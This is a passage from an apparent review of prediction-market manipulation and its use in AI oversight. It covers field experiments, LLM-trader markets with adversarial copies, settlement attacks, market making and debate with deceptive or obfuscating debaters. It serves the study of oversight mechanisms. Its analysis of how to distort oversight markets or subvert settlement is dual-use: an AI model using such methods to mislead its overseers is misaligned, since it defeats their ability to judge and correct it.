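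Six is also a minimum, because it assumes that everyone stakes all they have. Economists often model caution by assuming that traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth. Such traders would stake less than half of their 10 dollars even when the price is 0.90, and even less as the price approaches 0.50. If each trades once, about 15 of them would bring the price down to 0.60 and about 22 would bring it to 0.55, but no number of them would bring it all the way back to 0.50.

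An adversary needs less money to cast doubt on a probable error than to make an even chance look nearly certain, and its opponents need more money to counter it. Suppose the true chance of an error is 90% and the manipulator pushes the price down from 0.90 to 0.50. This costs 58.8 dollars and loses 36.8 dollars on average. The counter-traders now have to buy "error" contracts, which are expensive because an error is likely. They need 160.9 dollars to earn the same 36.8 dollars between them, which takes 17 people with 10 dollars each.

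### Choosing the liquidity

All these amounts are proportional to b. The table shows how they change, in dollars, for the push from 0.50 to 0.90 when the true chance is 50%.

| b | Cost of attack | Average reward for correction | Money needed for correction | Counter-traders with 10 dollars each | Market maker's largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.1 | 5.1 | 5.9 | 1 | 6.9 |
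| 100 | 160.9 | 51.1 | 58.8 | 6 | 69.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,609 | 511 | 588 | 59 | 693 |

When a manipulator has a fixed target price, a larger b makes the attack cost more and its correction pay more, but the counter-traders also need more capital. Many manipulators have a fixed budget instead. A larger b limits how far they can move the price, but also makes the distortion less attractive to correct. If the manipulator spends 160.9 dollars when b is 1,000, the price rises only from 0.50 to 0.57. Correcting this distortion takes 138.6 dollars, more than twice as much as correcting the larger one when b is 100, and earns only 11.2 dollars. Fourteen counter-traders with 10 dollars each would have to share that reward.

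A larger b also makes the price less responsive to honest traders. Suppose a market opens at 0.50, the true chance of an error is 90%, and six honest traders spend 10 dollars each on "error" contracts. They raise the price to 0.73 if b is 100 but only to 0.53 if b is 1,000. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science", because a few trades can move the price dramatically if b is too small, while even heavy trading hardly moves it if b is too large. They describe a variant by Othman and colleagues in which b grows as traders buy more contracts. An overseer using this variant would have to watch most closely at the start of trading, when manipulation is cheapest.

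The blog post *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information* treats the subsidy parameter b as what the overseer pays for evidence, and argues that b should be higher for more important questions. On this view, the overseer might lower b once key information becomes public. This is a sensible way to set the budget, but a high b attracts research only from people who can afford to trade on what they find.

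### Random bets in 817 markets

These calculations show what counter-traders could earn, but not whether they will notice a distortion and act on it. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this on Manifold, a website where users create and settle markets and trade in a play currency called Mana. During the experiment, users could not exchange Mana for cash but could donate it to charity at 100 Mana to the dollar. Manifold's market maker uses a different formula from the logarithmic rule, but its prices also rise as people buy.

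The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They raised the price by five percentage points in one group, lowered it by five in another and left the third alone. They moved each price with a single bet and did not bet again to keep it there. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

The bets opened a gap of about 10 points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap shrank to 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had reversed about 44% of the push after two months, with more than half of that reversal in the first week. The remaining gap was still statistically significant (p < 0.01).

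The reversal was stronger in busier markets and in those with an outside source of estimates. To identify markets with an outside source, Rasooly and Rozzi checked whether the same question appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting website. The table shows how much of the gap had disappeared after one week. Every row except the Metaculus one compares markets at or above the median with those below it.

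| Feature of the market | Reversal with more of it | Reversal with less of it | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |
| Total trading volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |

Only the first difference is significant at the usual 5% level. All five are in the direction the researchers predicted, but the features overlap, so they are not five independent confirmations. The researchers also did not assign these features at random, and a question that attracts many traders may also be one on which good evidence is easy to find. Even so, in the quarter of markets with the most traders, which averaged 56 traders each, 37% of the gap had disappeared after a week, compared with 25% in the whole sample.

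The loss of accuracy was small despite the lasting gap. A gap of 5.6 points means each push still moved the price by about 2.8 points on average. If every market kept a shift of that size, in a random direction, the mean squared error would rise by only about 0.0008, whereas a perfectly calibrated price of 0.50 already has a squared error of 0.25. But a shift that small can still flip a verdict when the price is close to the threshold, and a manipulator can choose those markets.

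Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 Manifold markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars. They pushed prices by four points and spent an average of 15.72 dollars per market. The gap shrank faster than in the main experiment, but on each of the six days with complete data, average prices were still higher in the markets they had pushed up. Much of the difference in speed may come from how active the markets were. Among markets with some trading in the previous 24 hours, the reversal was 51% with play money and 43% with the dollar-backed currency. These results don't suggest that cash incentives alone would have removed the distortion.

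### Why a small push may last

A small push leaves little for counter-traders to earn. Under the logarithmic rule with b at 100, a trader who moves the price from a correct 0.50 to 0.55 spends $10.50 and loses 50 cents on average. Whoever moves it back spends $9.50 to earn an average of 50 cents. The push to 0.90 moves the price eight times as far and offers counter-traders about a hundred times the reward.

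The reward in the main Manifold experiment was smaller still. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 Mana, or 2 dollars, to move by five points. Even in the most expensive markets they used, reversing a push from 0.50 to 0.55 would have earned about 10 cents' worth of Mana. Few people would research a question for that. But automated traders, which were common on Manifold, could act on a mispriced contract with little effort if they recognised it.

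Small errors are also hard to recognise. A trader who thinks a probability is between 0.45 and 0.60 has no clear reason to bet against a price of 0.55, but would bet against a price of 0.90. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that the price changes they caused lasted partly because the new prices still looked plausible.

Other traders may even take the new price as evidence. In the researchers' simulations, each trader's belief is a weighted average of a private estimate and the market price. With eleven traders who ignored the price and had widely different estimates, the market reversed about 40% of a five-point push. It reversed more with 61 traders, or when everyone privately agreed on the right probability. When traders adopted the market price as their belief, it reversed none of the push.

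The experiment does not show how large a push has to be before traders correct it, because every push in the main experiment was the same size. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a push of a given size would last longer in a market where moving the price costs more. Undoing it would require more money, and other traders might assume that whoever made such an expensive bet knew something they didn't.

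### Markets that recovered quickly

Several earlier field studies found that prices recovered within minutes, hours or days. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) placed bets of 500 and 1,000 dollars at racetracks and cancelled them before the race. The bets visibly moved the odds relative to those on a similar horse in the same race. Other bettors tended to put slightly more money on the chosen horse, but the net effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. Camerer concluded that some bettors read information into the bets and others did not, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

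Camerer ran a different test by cancelling his racetrack bets instead of leaving them in place. Racetrack odds depend on how much money is on each horse, so cancelling a bet removes its direct effect, and Camerer could measure only how other bettors had reacted. On Manifold, somebody had to trade against the researchers' bet to remove its effect.

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) made eleven planned sets of trades on the 2000 US presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa. They chose which party to support using a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index, and they left most of their bets in place. Their trades totaled $3,116, about 2% of the total volume, and they usually traded late in the evening, when few people would be watching. Other traders undid half of the average effect on prices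 within two hours and all of it within twelve.

The Iowa exchange ran one market on who would win the popular vote and another on each candidate's share of it. Real news about a candidate should normally affect both. When Rhode and Strumpf traded in only one, the other hardly moved, which suggests that traders did not mistake the bets for news. When they traded in both at once, as someone with inside information might, the effect lasted about a day. Prices also recovered more slowly in the later trials, even though the market had grown. Rhode and Strumpf suggest that less experienced traders had joined as the election approached.

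They also examined a much larger attack on TradeSports, an online betting exchange. On October 15, 2004, a single trader drove the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election from 54 to 10 within a few minutes. The price recovered in less than an hour. The attack required about $20,000 and was covered in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000, so a manipulator who wanted publicity could have considered it a success. Similarly, a distortion that lasts only half an hour might be enough to mislead an overseer who acts automatically on the latest price.

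In a third experiment, described in *An Investigation of the Effect of Malicious Manipulations on Prediction Market Performance* (Buckley, O'Brien and McGrath, 2013), 67 finance students forecast the prices of assets such as crude oil in week-long markets. In 36 of the 72 markets, four fake traders spent all their virtual cash on selling, which lowered the forecast by 6%. The students did not know about the fake traders. *The effect of malicious manipulations on prediction market accuracy* (Buckley and O'Brien, 2017) reports that the manipulation affected accuracy, but that the other traders rapidly reduced its effect.

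These markets probably recovered faster than Manifold's because their traders had better outside guides to the right price. The Iowa traders had opinion polls and a second market on the same vote, and Buckley and colleagues' students could look up the current price of the asset they were forecasting. The election markets also attracted far more attention. The Iowa exchange had about a thousand active investors in its presidential markets, whereas the average Manifold market in the experiment had 27 traders. The size of the push cannot fully explain the faster recovery, although Rhode and Strumpf moved the Iowa winner contract by an average of only 2.5 cents, half the size of the Manifold pushes.

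The Iowa markets corrected faster than Manifold's. If their prices had recovered as slowly, most of the effect would still have been there when Rhode and Strumpf saw it disappear. But with eleven sets of trades, Rhode and Strumpf could not rule out a small shift that persisted for weeks, because ordinary price movements would have hidden it. Rasooly and Rozzi could detect such a shift because they averaged over hundreds of markets.

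Most questions in AI oversight probably resemble the less active Manifold markets more than a market on a presidential election. Few people will care whether a particular program contains an error, and there may be no poll or second market to consult. An overseer could supply an outside estimate, for example by asking a separate group of reviewers before trading opens. The Metaculus result suggests this could help, but only a randomised test could show that the estimate itself causes faster correction.

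### Large traders and herding

Manipulators can also defend a false price instead of pushing it once and leaving. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates an election market with 100 well-informed traders and one "whale", a rich trader whose fixed estimate is too high. In each round, the informed traders receive a noisy but unbiased signal of the true value, update their estimates and bet accordingly.

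Under a simplified version of the model, each trader's order is proportional to the trader's money and to the gap between the trader's estimate and the price. The price m stops moving when the orders balance. If the whale has a share ρ of all the money and an estimate W, and the others correctly estimate the value as v, this happens when

(1 − ρ)(v − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0

which gives an error of

m − v = ρ(W − v)

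The price is therefore an average of the two estimates, weighted by money. If a whale has 40% of the money and values a contract at 0.60 when it is worth 0.50, the price stays at 0.54.

Smart and colleagues report that a whale needed about 40% of the money to cause a meaningful error in their simulations. This offers an overseer little reassurance, because their whale's estimate was only 0.10 too high. According to the formula, a manipulator who wanted a price of 0.90 could cause the same four-point error with 10% of the money. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, a manipulator with a third of the cash did more damage than moving the price a third of the way to its target would have done, but the traders there had much weaker information.

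The informed traders made money at the whale's expense, so unless the whale brings in more capital, its share of the total should shrink over time, and the distortion should shrink too. However, the simulation leaves out the cost of research, since every trader receives a new signal for free in each round.

Herding and slow learning can make a distortion last longer. The researchers let traders give a weight h to the market price when they updated their estimates, and a weight s to their own previous estimates within the remainder. With a whale that had 30% of the money, weights of 0.25 or 0.5 on the market price hardly slowed the recovery. When traders relied entirely on the price, the error faded much more slowly and the price began to oscillate. The paper's approximate condition for an error to die out, if all traders are alike, is

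h + (1 − h)s < 1

This holds unless traders consider only the market price (h = 1) or never change their minds (s = 1). Some imitation is therefore tolerable as long as new evidence keeps entering the market. The risk in an oversight market is that no trader looks at the program and everyone infers its quality from the price.

Smart and colleagues favour limits on order sizes or total budgets where regulators can enforce them. Such caps have uneven effects under the logarithmic rule. With b at 100 and a cap of 10 dollars per person, a lone manipulator can raise a correct price of 0.50 only to 0.55, and one counter-trader can restore it. The same manipulator can lower a correct price of 0.90 to 0.81, and restoring that price takes seven counter-traders. Caps also fail if one person can open many accounts. Seventeen accounts with 10 dollars each can push the price from 0.50 to 0.90.

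### Limits on each trade

An overseer can limit how far anyone may move the price in one turn, instead of capping how much each person can spend. Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, proposed this for markets where honest traders do not suspect manipulation. Their manipulator wants the highest possible price and doesn't care about losing money. Without this limit, it can pretend to have the strongest possible evidence and move the price accordingly in a single trade.

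Suppose the limit is five points and traders take turns. An honest trader whose estimate is 0.58 moves the price from 0.50 to 0.55 on the first turn. If nobody else trades in between, the trader moves it to 0.58 on the next turn and stops. Because this last move is smaller than the limit, the others can infer what the trader knows. A manipulator who imitates someone with extreme evidence keeps moving the price by the full limit for longer. Huang and Shoham therefore propose stopping the market once all but one of the traders have revealed their information, and using the price at that point.

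In simulations of the rule with two to four traders, the early price was closer on average to the correct estimate than the final price was, at every limit tested. In the most favourable cases, it was only a tenth as far away. With two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator's chance of being the last to reveal its supposed evidence was usually above 80%, compared with 50% without a limit. Stopping early helped most when honest traders rarely had extreme evidence. It helped little when most of them had strong evidence in the manipulator's favoured direction, because they then looked much like the manipulator.

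This protection also slows honest traders down. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially as the limit shrinks, although trading with the best limits in the simulations often took fewer than ten rounds. If the limit is too small, trading can also get stuck, because one trader keeps raising the price by the maximum amount while another keeps lowering it, and neither learns anything new about the other's evidence.

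The limit can also reduce the reward for research. Suppose a trader discovers that the true chance of an error is 90% when the price is 0.50. With b at 100 and no limit, the trader can move the price to 0.90 at once and earn 36.8 dollars on average. With a five-point limit, the trader earns only 7.5 dollars on average from the first turn. If other traders infer from this move that an error is more likely and raise the price themselves, the first trader may never earn most of the rest.

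Stopping early could even cut off the best-informed reviewer, because a person who has found an input that makes the program fail has extreme evidence and would keep pushing the price after everyone else had stopped. Huang and Shoham found that the rule barely reduced accuracy when there was no manipulator, but they attribute this mainly to their assumption that most evidence is moderate. Before closing such a market, an overseer could ask the last active trader to show the failing input, which a bluffing manipulator could not do.

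## Markets of language models with adversarial traders

Most questions in AI oversight would attract few human traders, but an overseer can run as many copies of a language model as it can pay for. Begin and colleagues tested how well a market of copies withstands adversaries and compared it with a debate among copies of the same model.

### Ten copies of one model

Each market had ten traders, all copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024 that is far behind current ones. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer. The researchers instructed honest traders to find the right answer and bet on it, and adversaries to find it and bet against it. Every trader started with 100 dollars and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions, each with three rounds of trading.

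Each trader named only an answer and how confident it was in that answer, and a program calculated the bet. If the confidence c exceeded the answer's price p, the program spent a fraction c − p of the trader's money, up to 95%. At a price of 0.50, a trader with 100 dollars and 95% confidence spends 45 dollars and raises the price to 0.68. If the next trader has the same amount of money and is just as confident in the other answer, it spends 63 dollars, because that answer's price has fallen to 0.32, and pushes the first answer's price down to 0.36. The rule therefore favours later traders, as long as they have money left. Begin and colleagues call it a heuristic, not the best strategy for this kind of market.

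In the debate, all ten copies answered with brief reasons, read one another's answers and answered again. There was no separate judge. The adversaries argued for the answer they thought was wrong. The table shows the share of questions each method got right, with 95% margins of error.

| Honest copies and adversaries | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 1 | 67.6% ± 5.2 | 74.0% ± 2.3 |
| 5 and 5 | 59.2% ± 6.7 | 67.3% ± 4.7 |
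| 2 and 8 | 58.8% ± 2.7 | 50.0% ± 11.3 |
| 1 and 9 | 59.6% ± 5.7 | 44.0% ± 4.5 |

Debate did better than the market when at least half the copies were honest, but worse when nearly all were adversaries. Begin and colleagues suggest that misleading arguments spread through a debate faster than the honest copies can correct them. Unlike this kind of debate, a market reduces the influence of adversaries who keep backing wrong answers, because they lose money and have less to bet on later questions.

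But this protection may not explain the whole result. The market answered 148 of 250 questions correctly with five adversaries, 147 with eight and 149 with nine, so the number of adversaries hardly mattered in this range. The adversaries may also have followed their instructions inconsistently. The errors of two honest copies had a correlation of 0.70, so if every adversary had reversed its honest answer, the correlation between its errors and an honest copy's would have been −0.70. The measured correlation was −0.33. A more capable model that followed its instructions reliably might cause more damage.

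The effect of a single adversary is unclear, because the paper gives 67.6%, with the same margin, both for nine honest traders and one adversary and for ten honest traders. Two other sets of markets with ten honest traders scored 68.0% and 70.4%. If the 67.6% is for the market with an adversary, the adversary made no detectable difference, since 68.0% is only one more correct answer out of 250. Otherwise, the paper reports no result for one adversary. Either way, the market that scored 67.6% did no better than a single copy answering alone, which scored 70.2%.

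### Adversaries that skip some bets

In another experiment, the adversaries skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above a threshold. Accuracy rose by as much as 22 percentage points.

| Adversaries skip when the true answer's price is above | Accuracy, 1 honest and 9 adversaries | Bets skipped | Accuracy, 2 honest and 8 adversaries | Bets skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never skip | 58.4% ± 11.0 | 0% | 55.2% ± 5.3 | 0% |
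| 0.40 | 75.2% ± 7.8 | 87% | 72.8% ± 4.0 | 87% |
| 0.55 | 72.8% ± 5.2 | 43% | 71.6% ± 5.9 | 43% |
| 0.65 | 75.2% ± 5.2 | 44% | 77.2% ± 7.0 | 46% |
| 0.75 | 74.4% ± 7.3 | 42% | 76.4% ± 5.7 | 42% |

Begin and colleagues call this self-deterrence, by which they mean that adversaries don't try to overturn a confident market because doing so costs too much. They present the result as extending Hanson and Oprea's theory to language models. The best scores are also higher than those of the all-honest markets, which could suggest that the adversaries made the market more accurate.

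However, the software imposed this restraint by cancelling the models' bets after looking up the price of the true answer. The models received the same instructions as before. The adversaries could also afford to attack, since each started with 100 dollars and pushing the true answer's price from 0.65 down to 0.50 costs about 26 dollars.

The rule gives the market information about the true answer, because it blocks adversaries' bets when the market is right and allows them when it is wrong. With this rule, even traders who know nothing would appear to improve accuracy. Suppose nine traders toss coins to decide which answer to back, and each bet moves the price one equal step up or down from 0.50. The true answer finishes ahead half the time. If a program cancels every bet that comes while the true answer is ahead, the true answer finishes ahead 75% of the time. The adversaries in the experiment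 could improve accuracy even more than coin tosses, because when the honest copies believed a misconception, an adversary that shared it would bet against it, and the rule let that bet through.

With a threshold of 0.40, the software cancelled 87% of the adversaries' bets, and accuracy was about as high as with the other thresholds. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping adversaries out of the market. The intervals also overlap with those of the all-honest markets, in one case by less than a percentage point, so the improvement may be real but is not established. Even a real improvement would not show that adversaries help, because an overseer would already need to know the answer to apply this rule.

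### Why copies make poor counter-traders

A market corrects a false price only if a trader with money disagrees with it. When Llama 3.1 8B has learned a misconception, nearly all its copies back the same wrong answer, and by their estimates betting against it would not be profitable. Ten copies had a correlation of 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent traders. Increasing the number of copies from five to forty added money to the market but not different opinions, and accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%.

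Begin and colleagues trace much of this similarity to preference optimization, a training stage that teaches a model to favour responses that evaluators prefer. They compared versions of Tulu 3, an openly released family of models, from before and after this stage. In the 70-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose from 67.9% to 78.1%, but the correlation between copies' errors also rose, from 0.47 to 0.75, which made the copies less useful for correcting one another.

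Mixing different models reduces the correlation between traders somewhat. Across four model families, the correlation averaged 0.40, close to the figure Kohli found among nine judges. At that level, ten traders are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Assigning different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, to copies of one model reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy was 73.2% with roles and 70.4% without, a difference well within the margins of error.

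Traders who hold different evidence still have to work out what the others know. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, ran 4,076 markets in which three language models each had part of the evidence. The markets came in four versions of increasing difficulty. In the easiest, each model saw one of three clues, and the answer was "yes" if at least two clues were positive. In the hardest, each saw two of the clues, and the answer was "yes" only if exactly two were positive. The median market priced the right answer close to 1 in the two easiest versions, at 0.73 in the third and at 0.50 in the hardest. In April 2026, newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better on all but the hardest version, where they tended to leave the price near 0.50 rather than push it confidently to the wrong answer.

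Galanis also varied the opening price between 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and found that it had no effect on accuracy on average, though it did in the hardest version. This suggests that language models can correct a misleading price when their evidence is good and the reasoning is manageable. This is an easier test than facing a manipulator, because nobody traded to hold the price at its opening level.

### The missing step in these experiments

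In Hanson and Oprea's theory, a manipulator improves accuracy because larger trading profits lead more people to pay for research. This could not happen in Begin and colleagues' experiment, because the number of traders was fixed, they could not buy evidence, and their bets depended only on confidence, price and wealth. A trader who profited from the adversaries' mistakes could bet more on its existing opinion but could not improve that opinion. The experiment therefore tests whether a market can withstand adversaries, but not the main reason to expect them to make it more accurate.

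Galanis's markets leave out the same step, because the models received their clues for free. The average trader lost 46 pounds, whereas the theoretical benchmark predicted a gain of 25. Traders who lose money even with free clues have little reason to buy more. Galanis does cite separate work with Mikhalishchev showing that markets become more accurate as information becomes cheaper.

A direct test would let traders spend their own money on research, such as extra reasoning time or a run of the program under review. Researchers could then add a manipulator with an unpredictable target and see whether traders buy more research and whether the price becomes more accurate. Language models suit this test because researchers can record exactly how much computing each trader buys. But the traders would have to buy different evidence from one another for the price to become more accurate.

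### Paying correctors without a known answer

TruthfulQA has an answer key, so every bet could pay out based on the correct answer. An overseer who needs a market because nobody can check the answer must find another way to decide what each trader is paid.

One option is to pay them according to a later forecast. In the design of Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, traders report probabilities one after another, and the market has a fixed chance of ending after each report. The last few traders receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid as if the final report r were the truth, so a trader who moves the price from p to q receives

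b [r ln(q / p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))]

This mechanism rewards a trader for moving the price towards the final report. The last trader has seen all the earlier reports and so usually knows the most. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no trader gains by lying if the others are honest. The proof requires, among other things, that the traders' evidence is independent given the true answer.

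Copies of one model violate that condition, so a trader who corrects an error can lose money. Suppose most copies think a program is sound and the price of "error" is 0.10. One trader finds an input that makes the program fail and raises the price to 0.80. If b is 100 and the contract settles on the truth, that trader earns 208 dollars. If the contract instead settles on the report of the last trader, who shares the original mistake and reports 0.10, the trader who found the failure loses 115 dollars. A saboteur among the last few traders also loses nothing by lying, because the flat fee does not depend on its report.

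The 2024 review *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* is sceptical of a simpler version, in which a market settles on its own final price. It compares such a market to a bubble, because nothing outside the market gives the contracts a value. It describes a market on scientific replications that researchers settled this way after the replications took too long. The market predicted 75% of the replications correctly, but this is not evidence that the method works, because participants traded expecting the market to settle on the replication results.

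*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) reports more favorable results for peer prediction, a family of methods that reward participants by comparing their reports with one another. It found that resistance to deception increased with the number of participants and with the gap in ability between the participants and those assessing them. These results come from evaluating and training models, not from markets in which traders could correct a price.

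Another option is to settle on evidence that the traders submit. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Markets*, use the question of which AI model is better at a task. Traders submit test questions along with their bets, and the market closes after a set number of questions. It then picks the winner at random, with better odds for the model that answered more of them. If the two models answered shares θ₁ and θ₂ correctly, the first wins with probability

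1 / (1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ))

A larger τ limits how much any one trader's choice of questions can affect the result, but makes the settlement less accurate. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the other answers 60. With τ at 0.1, the better model wins 88% of the time. If an adversary's choice of questions raises the weaker model's score to 70, this falls to 73%. With τ at 1, the same interference lowers the chance only from 55% to 52%, but the better model wins barely more than half the time even in an honest market. Hossain and colleagues show that, under their payment rule, a trader gains little by withholding evidence. They rely on an AI judge to catch fabricated evidence, with financial stakes for anyone who disputes its rulings.

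Paying for evidence can also make settlement less accurate. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) describes a simulation in which a monitor collected the evidence used to settle contracts. When the monitor earned a fee for every report, it filed many repeat reports, and the number of wrongly settled contracts rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulated world.

### When an adversary can influence settlement

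Many public markets let people vote on disputed outcomes. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome and put down a deposit. If someone challenges it, holders of a digital token called UMA vote. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that no independent check follows the vote. Their example is a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025. The market, which had about 7 million dollars in trading volume, settled as "yes" although no qualifying agreement existed.

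An attacker can profit from such a vote by first buying contracts on the losing side. Ten thousand contracts at 2 cents cost 200 dollars and pay 10,000 dollars if the vote goes the wrong way. Liu and colleagues therefore propose that voters put up a stake, which a higher level of review can confiscate if they vote for a false outcome. The stake needed to control the vote must at least equal the possible gain, which they estimate from the value of the outstanding contracts. In AI oversight, most of the gain may come from outside the market. A company that wants approval for a dangerous system might willingly lose a stake that would deter an ordinary trader.

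Influencing how a market settles can do a lot of damage, as in the Bitcoin contracts that Dai and colleagues studied. When the market gave one side a 90% to 100% chance just before the close, that side normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time in windows where a suspicious burst of Bitcoin trading went against it.

This risk weakens the incentive to correct a price even before the contract settles. If an adversary can overturn a true result 34% of the time, a contract on the truth is worth only 66 cents to a trader who is certain of it. Counter-traders who care only about profit would not push the price above that. The likely manipulators whom Dai and colleagues identified made money, unlike the manipulator in Hanson and Oprea's model. Most of it came from ordinary traders, who lost $7.6 million in the manipulated windows.

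Polymarket solved most of the problem by changing its settlement rule. In August 2026, it began settling these contracts on an average price, and from August 14 it used the average over the last 60 seconds. A push in the final ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect. The accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as likely manipulators in the 79 days before the change made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during that period, and $8,000 over an equally long period afterwards. A longer contract also helped, as manipulation was largely absent from Polymarket's fifteen-minute version.

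An overseer could settle a contract using many tests, or the rulings of several reviewers chosen after trading closes. This makes an attack harder if the adversary has to influence each test or reviewer separately. Averaging the rulings does not help if the same misleading argument fools every reviewer.

### Market making with an adversary

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposed a way to train models using a person's considered judgement in place of the truth. One model, the predictor, forecasts what a human judge will think about a question after hearing all the arguments. A second model, the adversary, produces an argument meant to change that forecast as much as possible. The two repeat these steps until the forecast stops changing. After training, the overseer keeps the predictor and discards the adversary.

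Suppose the predictor gives a 30% chance that the judge will find an error in a program. The adversary points to an input that makes the program fail, the forecast rises to 95%, and the adversary earns a reward for the 65-point change. If the adversary instead invented an error that a later argument would expose, the judge's final view would not change. A well-trained predictor would learn to ignore such claims, so the adversary would earn nothing for them.

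Unlike a manipulator with a fixed target, this adversary gains by pushing the forecast in whichever direction it can move it furthest. It must also care only about the next change, because an adversary that planned ahead could raise the forecast from 30% to 95% with a lie and then expose its own lie, which would earn it 130 points of movement without telling the judge anything useful. Hubinger therefore wants a check during training that neither model plans ahead, and suggests letting each new adversary question earlier versions of itself to uncover lies.

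The predictor learns what will persuade the judge, and that may differ from what is true. Hubinger acknowledges that training could settle on a false answer if the judge finds false arguments more convincing than true ones. The adversary therefore corrects mistakes only when the truth is more persuasive than the falsehood.

The first implementations tested only parts of this proposal. In 2024, Holmes built a small version without the training, described in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) also used prompts without training. Two copies of the same model served as predictor and adversary, and the predictor gave its own probability instead of forecasting a separate judge's view. After each forecast, the adversary wrote a one-sentence argument to raise or lower it as much as possible. The exchange ended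 when the last three forecasts were within 0.2 of one another, or after ten forecasts.

Gho and colleagues compared the first and final answers of 16 models on five sets of questions. Accuracy rose in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and question set and fell in the other 22. On TruthfulQA, the average gain was 2.7 points for the GPT models, 5.0 for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen. On questions about justice, the Qwen models gained 10 points on average, while the other two families lost about one point.

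These gains come from criticism by an essentially honest partner. Gho and colleagues instructed the arguing copy not to make up information, and they state that they assumed good faith and did not explore deceptive behaviour. They did not report a comparison with models that reconsidered their answers without a partner. Begin and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2% after three rounds of revising its own answers. Reconsidering alone therefore does not guarantee an improvement, but the same model also lost 0.6 points on TruthfulQA when it had a partner.

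A commenter on Hubinger's post raised a different objection, that the judge has to reach the right answer from the arguments it has read. Suppose a judge can add only two numbers at a time and must check the sum of 1,024 numbers. Without trusting anyone's subtotals, the judge needs 1,023 additions. If two debaters oppose each other, one can point to the half whose subtotal is wrong, then to the wrong half of that half, and so on, reaching in ten steps a single false addition, which the judge can check.

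## Opposing debaters before a judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through arguments like the one over the sum of 1,024 numbers. Two systems argue about a question, a judge picks the winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. When a question has two possible answers and the debaters defend different ones, one of them has to defend the wrong answer.

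Wells and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, note that many safety researchers think of debate as a way to get a verdict on a single question, whereas the 2018 proposal was about training. The hope was that honesty would be the easiest way to win debates, so a system trained to win them would learn to answer honestly. A judge giving a single verdict has to be right, but training can work despite many wrong verdicts as long as better answers receive more reward on average.

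### What has to be true for debate to work

The case for debate assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In the addition example, a debater who claims a false total must support it with one false subtotal after another, while the opponent only has to point to an error. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) proposes measuring a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, which would show whether the assumption holds for that design.

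The honest debater must also be able to find the flaw. A dishonest debater may present a long argument containing one mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater then knows that the conclusion is wrong but can't show where the argument fails. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, presents a form of debate designed to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* still lists a solution to this problem as missing, along with good human input.

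Finally, the judge has to recognise a genuine objection. The UK AI Security Institute notes that malicious debaters in OpenAI's human studies, which Barnes described in 2020, could win by using ambiguous language.

A weakness in one premise limits how much the others can help. Suppose 26 of 100 programs are faulty and a judge working alone would approve all 100, getting 74 verdicts right. An opponent finds the flaw in 80% of the faulty programs, and the judge accepts 70% of these objections. Debate then catches 56% of the faulty programs, or about 15. But an opponent who must always attack will also object to the 74 sound programs. If the judge accepts more than about 20% of these false objections, debate produces fewer right verdicts than approving everything.

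### A counter-trader whom the judge pays

The honest debater earns its reward by moving the judge away from a false answer, much like a trader who profits by betting against a manipulator. Consultancy, which has no opposing debater, resembles a market in which nobody trades against the manipulator. One capable opponent may be enough in a debate, but a market may need many traders with enough money between them.

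However, a debater who is right wins only if the judge agrees, whereas a counter-trader makes money when the contract settles on the truth, even if every other trader disagreed. A market manipulator also has to spend money on trades, while a debater can make as many false claims as the word limit allows and loses only if the judge sees through them.

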